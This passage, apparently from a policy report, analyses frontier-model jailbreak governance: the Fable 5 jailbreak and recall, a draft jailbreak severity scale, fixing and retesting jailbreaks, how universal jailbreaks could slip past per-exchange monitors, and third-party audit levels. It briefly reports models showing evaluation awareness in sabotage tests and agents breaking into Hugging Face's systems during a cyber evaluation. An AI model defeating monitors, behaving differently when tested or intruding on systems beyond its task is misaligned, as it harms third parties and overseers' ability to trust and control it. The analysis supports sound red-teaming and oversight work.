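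An interested party carried out the comparison, and it has other limits. Anthropic reports that the weaker models could do the work but not how often they succeeded, and a model that succeeds on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty tries. More importantly, the flaws were easy to find, so the weaker models' success doesn't show what the jailbreak would have produced on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

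A better test would use the jailbreak on a set of flaws that are hard to find, and compare the results with those of GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without the jailbreak. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found no more than GPT-5.5, Anthropic would be right that the technique was harmless. If it came close to Mythos 5, the government's alarm would look justified, however trivial Amazon's examples were. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

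Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the model had done what defenders need it to do. Few others could review it because Amazon had not published the report, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*.

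Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 people had signed it by 15 June, including staff at Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could use other models to do the same things.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says he thinks the jailbreak let Fable 5 produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, which helps an attacker plan and a defender check a repair. He thinks only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help. He adds that Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 search an entire operating system for flaws.

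The signatories know the work well, but they also want permissive tools for their own jobs, and most of them probably relied on Moussouris's reading of the report. They claimed more than they needed to when they wrote in their letter that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model, and if the signatories were right, there would have been little reason to restrict Mythos. Their narrower claim, that other models could match Amazon's examples, doesn't depend on the broader one and has much better support.

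### Whether any narrow jailbreak should justify a recall

Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models for narrow jailbreaks, they would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That follows if every model has narrow jailbreaks, which most experts believe. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. If each narrow jailbreak led to a suspension of that length, about 20 a year would keep a model off the market permanently.

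The government may have been applying a narrower standard, under which it steps in only if a model has reached Mythos's level and its developer declines to fix a known jailbreak. In June 2026, only Anthropic's models would have met the first condition, according to the administration. Other developers have since caught up. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk in September, so at least two companies would now have models that meet it.

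The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic doesn't object to a government veto in principle, but wants it to rest on a statute, a fair process and technical facts.

### The fix and what it cost

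Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, though they eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 had already returned for some US organisations on 26 June, according to the timeline *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

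The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and it applies to one technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. Anthropic says that in the rare cases when the block fails, the answer may still lack the detail an attacker would need. A block rate for close variants of the technique would be more informative, because a blocked attacker will usually change something before trying again.

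Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant both, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted it to act against the model. But the public knows of this judgement only through Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner, states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't make that claim.

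Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that she was wrong about whether it could be fixed, but she seems to have been right that a fix would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. Within days of the model's return, some users complained of worse performance. In a later post, Moussouris objected that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding defenders back.

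If Anthropic's tests are right, the fix may have done more harm than good. An attacker who loses the technique can use another model for the same work, while Fable 5's legitimate users face extra refusals every day. The case for the fix is stronger if the technique could have produced more than Amazon's examples, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it could.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

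### Whether the testing failed

Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a pre-launch tester finding the technique that Amazon found within two days of release. In that sense, the testers missed it. But they were mainly testing whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had said that narrow ones would turn up. Amazon's finding doesn't contradict either point.

Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak hardly weakened the protection the safeguards were meant to provide. Its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company says Amazon's finding falls within that margin. On this view, the technique unlocked something Anthropic would have allowed if it could reliably tell such requests from harmful ones.

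This argument is convincing for the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's published categories treat finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk dual use, and the company aims to block only searches that go beyond what other models can do. It is less convincing for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it intends Fable 5's classifiers to block, with no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. The classifiers therefore seem to have missed one output in Amazon's report that they should have blocked. That output may have done no harm, but describing the whole finding as an intrusion into the safety margin is too generous.

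A test for universal jailbreaks leaves a regulator unprepared for such a case, because a result of "no universal jailbreak found" does not show how many narrow ones the testers found or what the worst of them unlocked. If Anthropic had published a count of narrow jailbreaks before the launch, with a rating for each, officials could have compared Amazon's report with findings they already knew about. This might not have changed their decision, particularly if they had other reasons for it, but they would at least have had a technical record to argue over on 12 June.

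The disagreement was over whether the jailbreak was serious, which is the third step in the sequence from coverage to a fix. More testing wouldn't have settled it. If a tester had found the same jailbreak in May, Anthropic would presumably have judged it minor, as it did in June, and released the model anyway.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for making that judgement, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

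An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability only | Many distinct targets or types of attack |
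| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example of each extreme. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

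Assessors may raise the provisional level if the formula understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, can't be fixed soon, or is more dangerous in combination with another open finding. They may not lower it, so a developer can't calculate a high score and then argue for a lower one.

Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain by Anthropic's tests, and so rate CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and its first question, about capability gain, is the one Anthropic had based its defence on. The question is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they lack can't make the world much more dangerous.

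The case also shows a gap in the rules for discoverability. Amazon's technique was simple and took at most two days to find, which suggests a high score. But Amazon kept it confidential at first, and under the draft that can lower the score to zero. A score that low seems wrong for a jailbreak that other people could easily find on their own.

### How the Log4Shell example works

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw at different times.

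Suppose this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. Capability gain is high because the attacker could not otherwise have found it. If the technique finds only this one vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth, and the total may be lower than the danger warrants. The assessors can then raise the level, since the draft lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

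Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same output. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

A rating therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak rated CJS-3 in January might rate CJS-1 in June if other companies have since released models that can do the same work, even if the jailbreak and the original model haven't changed. Developers would have to re-rate old findings periodically, and a regulator comparing two companies' records would need to know which tools each had used as the baseline.

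### Objections to the scale

**The baseline depends on the least careful developer.** Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can hide a rise in overall danger. If a model as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 matched Mythos's hacking skills, the capability gain from jailbreaking any other Mythos-class model could fall to zero. Each developer could then truthfully report that its own jailbreaks were harmless, even though anyone could get help with a serious cyberattack. A regulator would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all the tools available to them.

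**A demonstration may understate the jailbreak.** Under the draft, an assessor judges how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker, but usually has only the finder's examples to go on. Someone who reports a jailbreak responsibly may stop after a few easy examples, as Amazon perhaps did, so the assessor should try the technique on harder tasks before scoring it. This takes time and access to the model.

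**Developers grade themselves.** Resilient Cyber argues that a scale controlled by the companies whose models it covers will have the same credibility problem as software makers rating their own flaws. A developer has a lot to lose from a high rating. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it lost its two most powerful models. The floor only partly protects against this, because a developer can still be lenient with the scores that go into it. It could choose an easy task or a generous baseline, which would reduce capability gain to zero and end the assessment there.

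An outside assessor could repeat the scoring if the developer published the tasks, the comparison models and their success rates. Resilient Cyber would also move the work to a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, a non-profit group that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other developers' models and rate their severity before anyone decides on a response. Government agencies have better access to classified information about attackers, and they have no product to sell. But in June the government was in a bitter dispute with the company whose model it was judging, and it gave no technical reasons in its letter. CNAS's proposal would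 probably have helped if officials had waited for the assessment and published enough of it for others to check, because an agency that rated jailbreaks in secret would have the same credibility problem as a developer.

**The scale leaves out where the model is running.** Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. It cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a precedent. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to repair flaws, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The government has since replaced that approach with one that gives circumstances more weight. A CJS level could be misused in the same way if a law tied deadlines or recalls to the level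 alone.

CNAS's four criteria fill part of this gap. Three of them (universality, what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely people could obtain or reproduce it) roughly correspond to Anthropic's axes. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, across a conversation, or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, but it seems worth scoring separately because serious cyberattacks usually take many steps.

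**Other kinds of harm need different severity scales.** The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the classifiers it accompanies don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Some of its reasoning wouldn't apply to other harms. Anthropic tolerates a good deal of vulnerability finding because defenders can fix the flaws it reveals, but nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses in the same way after a model helps someone design a pathogen. Capability gain is also a poor measure of harm to individuals. If a jailbroken model makes a sexual image of a real person without her consent, the harm to her is the same even if other software could have made one.

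By late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum published its own draft framework the same month. If an industry body controlled the definitions, a single company would find it harder to change them after an embarrassing incident, but developers would still be setting the standard for their own products.

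## What happens between a finding and the release

A severity rating mainly helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum intends its draft framework as a shared standard for the teams who write the fixes, according to Tom's Hardware. But the Forum is collecting comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime, so for now developers rank findings by their own methods. They then have to reproduce each jailbreak, repair the system, attack it again and decide whether to release the model. If any of these steps goes wrong, a jailbreak that testers found early enough to fix can still reach the public.

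### Reproducing the jailbreak

An engineer who receives a report first tries to reproduce the attack, which can fail by chance. A jailbreak that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A hurried engineer might then close the report, even though an attacker would keep trying.

Testers and engineers may also use different versions of the system. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 worked through a custom connection that mirrored the product's behaviour, which reduces this risk. For the next flagship model, OpenAI asked testers to submit a record of each attack so that its staff could repeat it, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

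OpenAI says that before launching GPT-5.6 it mitigated everything the private firms found, but it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks from UK AISI. The difference may just be careful drafting, but some of UK AISI's jailbreaks may still have worked on launch day. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them it fixed, or whether UK AISI confirmed any of the fixes.

### Blocking a technique and removing the weakness

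A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by correcting the faulty code, which stops every attack that depended on it. A language model rarely has equivalent code to correct, because whether it answers a disguised request depends on billions of learned numbers. Developers therefore often train the model or its classifiers on examples of the attack and hope that the system also learns to resist attacks it hasn't seen.

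Suppose a jailbreak technique works in 50 variations, and a new classifier blocks the reported one and 39 others. The developer can truthfully say it has fixed the reported jailbreak, which will fail whenever it is retested. But an attacker who tries the variations at random will need about five attempts, on average, to find one of the ten that still work.

UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported. In effect, it judged that OpenAI had blocked particular techniques without fixing the underlying weakness. UK AISI's results support that view, since it found universal jailbreaks after each round of repairs.

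A developer can check whether a repair also stops attacks it wasn't built on by testing the system with techniques kept out of the repair. OpenAI did this in several ways for GPT-6 Astra. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, so the repairs seem to cover attacks similar to the original ones. However, OpenAI's searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI repaired those too, and at launch it was still testing the repairs against new attacks.

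OpenAI also measured how often Astra, without its other safeguards, refused a fixed set of attack prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cyber prompts. These rates combine prompts from familiar and unfamiliar attackers, but even if every failure came from the unfamiliar program, Astra would have refused about 95% of that program's biology prompts and 83% of its cyber prompts.

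This is fairly good evidence that the training taught Astra something more general than how to recognise particular attacks. But the attacking programs wrote their prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so an attacker who has studied Astra would probably do better. OpenAI also kept attackers that adapt during a conversation out of training, and reports that Astra improved against them too.

Broader fixes tend to block more legitimate work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

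A developer that later tries to reduce needless refusals can accidentally undo part of an old repair. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But it also handled fewer severe biology requests safely, 94.3% compared with 95.8%. The second drop is small, but it shows why developers need to rerun old attacks on each new model.

### When testers receive the wrong system

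After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards, but a configuration fault kept UK AISI from verifying them. OpenAI says the fault was in the version it gave UK AISI, while The Decoder says it was in the deployed version. If only UK AISI's version was faulty, customers may have had working safeguards that UK AISI hadn't been able to check, but if the deployed version was faulty, their safeguards may have been weaker than OpenAI thought. OpenAI is probably the better source on its own configuration, but neither account explains what the fault was.

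OpenAI also reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but it doesn't report the same for UK AISI's jailbreak. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model even though the retest was incomplete.

Simple precautions would make this mistake less likely. The developer could record exactly which model, classifiers and settings the testers received, and an auditor could compare that record with the launched product without running any attacks. Testers could also begin each session with a few requests that the safeguards should definitely block. These checks matter because tests often don't use the live product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted.

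A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed this awareness in 3.2% of ordinary runs and 9% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo counted only awareness that the model put into words, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, so the rate may have risen since. Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of a model's own conduct, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a jailbreak test, if the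 tester gets a prohibited answer, the jailbreak works whether or not the model recognised the test. But awareness could still hide a jailbreak if the model refused an obviously artificial request that it would have answered for a plausible customer, so testers should make their requests realistic.

### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. In biology, it hypothesised that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals or bans would slow the attacker down. In cybersecurity, it argued that the effort required rises exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each exchange.

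If each exchange is a separate obstacle, an attacker with a 90% chance of getting through each of 50 exchanges would complete all of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But a universal jailbreak removes most of these obstacles at once. Some of the jailbreaks UK AISI found kept working through long tasks, so an attacker would have to find only one such jailbreak.

The model can also carry out much of the chain without further help. In a separate capability test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was simpler than a real company's. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Someone using a jailbroken model may therefore be able to assign it, as a single long task, an attack that would take a human 32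 steps.

This leaves OpenAI relying heavily on monitoring and account bans, and here a long attack helps the defender. If the monitor has a fixed, independent chance of noticing each exchange, its chance of noticing the attack at least once grows quickly:

| Chance of noticing each exchange | Chance of noticing a 10-exchange attack | Chance of noticing a 100-exchange attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
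| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Even a poor monitor would catch most long attacks if its misses were independent. But if a jailbreak gets past the monitor in the same way every time, the monitor is no more likely to catch an attack of a hundred exchanges than an attack of one. UK AISI's jailbreaks may well have worked this way, because its experts could read the monitor's reasoning while developing them. The monitor's 80.6% catch rate for cyber cases doesn't show whether they did, because OpenAI didn't measure it specifically on sessions that used a working universal jailbreak.

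OpenAI also has to act on a warning in time. A review the next morning would be too late to stop an attack that takes two hours. OpenAI describes automated reviews, occasional human reviews and a range of penalties, but gives no figures for how quickly it restricts an attacker or how soon a banned attacker returns with a new account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can include a user identifier with each request, but this is optional. Without it, OpenAI may have trouble telling one attacker from the product's thousands of legitimate users.

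In a direct test, several teams would get ordinary accounts and a universal jailbreak that still works, and would use them to attack a simulated company. The staff who review accounts wouldn't know about the exercise. The testers would record how many attacks finished before OpenAI intervened, and how much time and money it took to start again after a ban. They should include attacks of different lengths, because longer attacks should fail more often if OpenAI's argument is right. If a jailbreak completed short and long attacks equally often, the later safeguards would be adding little. The exercise would also have to be fairly large, because even if OpenAI stopped 20 attacks out of 20, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 14%.

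The closest published evidence is OpenAI's CyberGym result. It shows that real-time blocking can stop one jailbreak over a long task, but it doesn't cover account bans or the jailbreaks that UK AISI found.

The cost of a jailbreak deters some attackers more than others. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement that accompanied FAR.AI's comparison, warns that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to another. Someone who wants routine hacking help can use a model that is cheap to jailbreak, so Sol's safeguards do little to reduce that kind of harm overall. Someone who needs Sol's more advanced skills has fewer alternatives, and the higher cost may put off an amateur. But OpenAI's threat scenarios include a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks, and its list of possible attackers includes mid-sized states. Such attackers could easily pay several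 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for a jailbreak.

OpenAI's argument therefore seems reasonable for attackers with little money or skill, one of the groups its safeguards aim to stop. For well-funded attackers, the argument depends on monitoring and enforcement, and OpenAI hasn't published a test of how well those work against a universal jailbreak.

### Changes after release

On 6 August 2026, four weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT under the same names. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update. A tester reporting a jailbreak of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month would have had to specify whether it affected the July or August version.

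OpenAI applied the same set of safeguards to the August versions. But it trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, and a retrained model could produce slightly different internal signals that make an existing classifier less accurate. In the August card's jailbreak test, the models performed about as well as recent predecessors, but OpenAI ran the test without the full production safeguards, so it wouldn't show whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

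On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, again with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. Both models are better at refusing than their predecessors. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, UK AISI was well placed to check whether its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also worked on the new models.

UK AISI may not have had the chance to test some models' safeguards before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their September releases with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. UK AISI did test Astra before its release, but OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak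 testing doesn't mention UK AISI testing the safeguards.

Some changes after release make a system safer. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to fix newly reported jailbreaks. It can also apply Astra's stricter refusals to an account that starts to look high-risk. Both measures depend on someone noticing the jailbreak or the attacker.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.6. UK AISI and the private firms could report jailbreaks and press for fixes, but they had no power to block the release.

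Outside findings changed what OpenAI released. It updated the safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in response to UK AISI's jailbreaks, and adjusted its policies for GPT-5.6 in response to the private firms' findings. Cases in which an outsider's jailbreak postponed a launch are much harder to find, and OpenAI's accounts of jailbreak testing for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra don't describe one.

Astra's release is the best-documented delay. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test the safeguards, after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had also recently paused some training because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI doesn't attribute Astra's delay to a jailbreak that an outside tester found.

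The four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, so Astra's launch didn't show how the company would respond to a serious outside finding that it couldn't fix in time. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the work. Weaker jailbreaks may have existed but wouldn't have counted.

In the Fable 5 case, an outside finding did take a model off the market, but only after launch and through a government order.

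Developers may be acting on outside testers' findings even though no delays have been documented. They may fix most of the problems in time for the planned launch, postpone the launch without announcing it, or launch on schedule and continue the repairs afterwards. An outsider would need the original launch schedule and a list of the findings still open on launch day to tell which happened, and OpenAI's published accounts of its jailbreak testing include neither.

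## What auditors can see and whom they answer to

What an audit can find depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could look up the planned launch date and the jailbreaks still unfixed on launch day, but those records would help much less in finding a jailbreak that OpenAI doesn't know about. Whether the public hears about the findings depends partly on who pays the auditor and who approves the report.

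### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, auditors get more access and time, and accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

An AAL-1 audit examines one system. The auditors query several versions of it, switch its classifiers on and off, and interview key staff, but rely heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, auditors get grey-box access, rerun a sample of the company's tests, and check whether staff follow the written policies. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything. AAL-4 is for cases in which the company may be trying to cheat, and adds surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware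 checks.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Undiscovered jailbreak | False or selective claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | May find easy ones | Catches glaring contradictions, misses deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Better chance, with more time and a view of each safeguard | Catches cherry-picked results and skipped tests in the areas sampled |
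| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Better again, with full access and repeated testing | Catches most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Little better than AAL-3 | Catches even well-funded deception |

Brundage and colleagues mostly describe how well audits at each level catch a company's errors and deceptions, so the jailbreak column is an inference from the access auditors have at each level. They also stress that the costs are very uncertain.

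They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. In their view, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. That audit dealt with the model's own conduct, not with users who jailbreak it.

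### Why audits are better at checking claims

Suppose a developer has logged 200 jailbreaks and says it has fixed them all, but 20 still work. An auditor who reruns 30 chosen at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that still works. The auditor can sample this way because the log lists every jailbreak the developer says it has fixed, but no such list exists for undiscovered jailbreaks.

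A developer could omit its worst findings from the log, but they would usually leave traces elsewhere, such as in testers' reports, invoices, emails and staff memories. An AAL-2 auditor can compare several of these with the log. For example, the auditor can ask about a missing round if the company paid for ten rounds of testing but published the results of only nine.

An undiscovered jailbreak leaves no such traces, and staff can't reveal it in interviews because they don't know about it either. Much of the extra effort at the higher levels goes into catching companies that lie, so it does little to find such a jailbreak. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit may miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about.

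An audit can still help people interpret a search that found nothing. If a developer reports that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, an auditor can check how many hours they worked, what they could see and how they defined "universal". With these ordinary record checks, a regulator could judge roughly how much to trust the result.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. Developers run preview versions, customised versions and internal models alongside their main product, and any of these may have weaker safeguards. Developers may also loosen a filter soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. A conclusion about jailbreaks might lapse as soon as someone published a new technique.

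### What deeper access adds to the search

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access. It distinguishes white-box access, which includes a model's weights and the ability to retrain it, from "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's test results.

White-box access makes automated searches more efficient because a program that can read the weights can calculate which changes would strengthen an attack, whereas a black-box program has to use trial and error. Auditors can also examine each safeguard separately, as UK AISI did in some of its work with OpenAI. They can retrain a copy of the model to find out what dangerous abilities its refusals hide, which helps them judge how serious a future jailbreak could be.

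Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose where to look. If they learn that the developer spent a month attacking the biology safeguards and only two days on the cyber safeguards, they can concentrate on cyber. This may be the most worthwhile kind of access to grant, because it saves a lot of testing time without exposing the weights.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods work about as well as white-box ones against language models, and that attacks devised by people are among the most effective. Their evidence comes from very old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it doesn't show how much white-box access would speed up a search for jailbreaks of the layered safeguards used in 2026.

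*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and this access carries fewer risks than deeper access. Customers may be unable to exploit a weakness that auditors find using the weights, so auditors should try to reproduce it through an ordinary account before reporting it as a jailbreak. If they can't, the weakness is still a useful warning, because a better attacker might exploit it later.

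### What deeper access risks

A leak of the weights could do more harm than most jailbreaks, because whoever obtained them could run the model without most of its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors either run their analyses remotely, without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Remote access still needs careful design, because a user may be able to reconstruct weights from some kinds of output.

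Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. That weakens the case for refusing auditors access that many employees already have. But every additional person with access adds some risk, and an auditor's file of working jailbreaks would be a target for theft.

Information can also leak from the auditor to the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluators' test data. Such training would make the tests much less informative if reused. One solution is secure hardware that hides the tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

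### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Access is of little use if auditors don't report the problems they find. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make auditors in Gujarat, India, more honest.

Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure the factories' emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably made up their figures.

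The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other factories reported paying an average of about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, which the researchers called backchecks.
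- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of readings in backchecks were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

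Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the factories.

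The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

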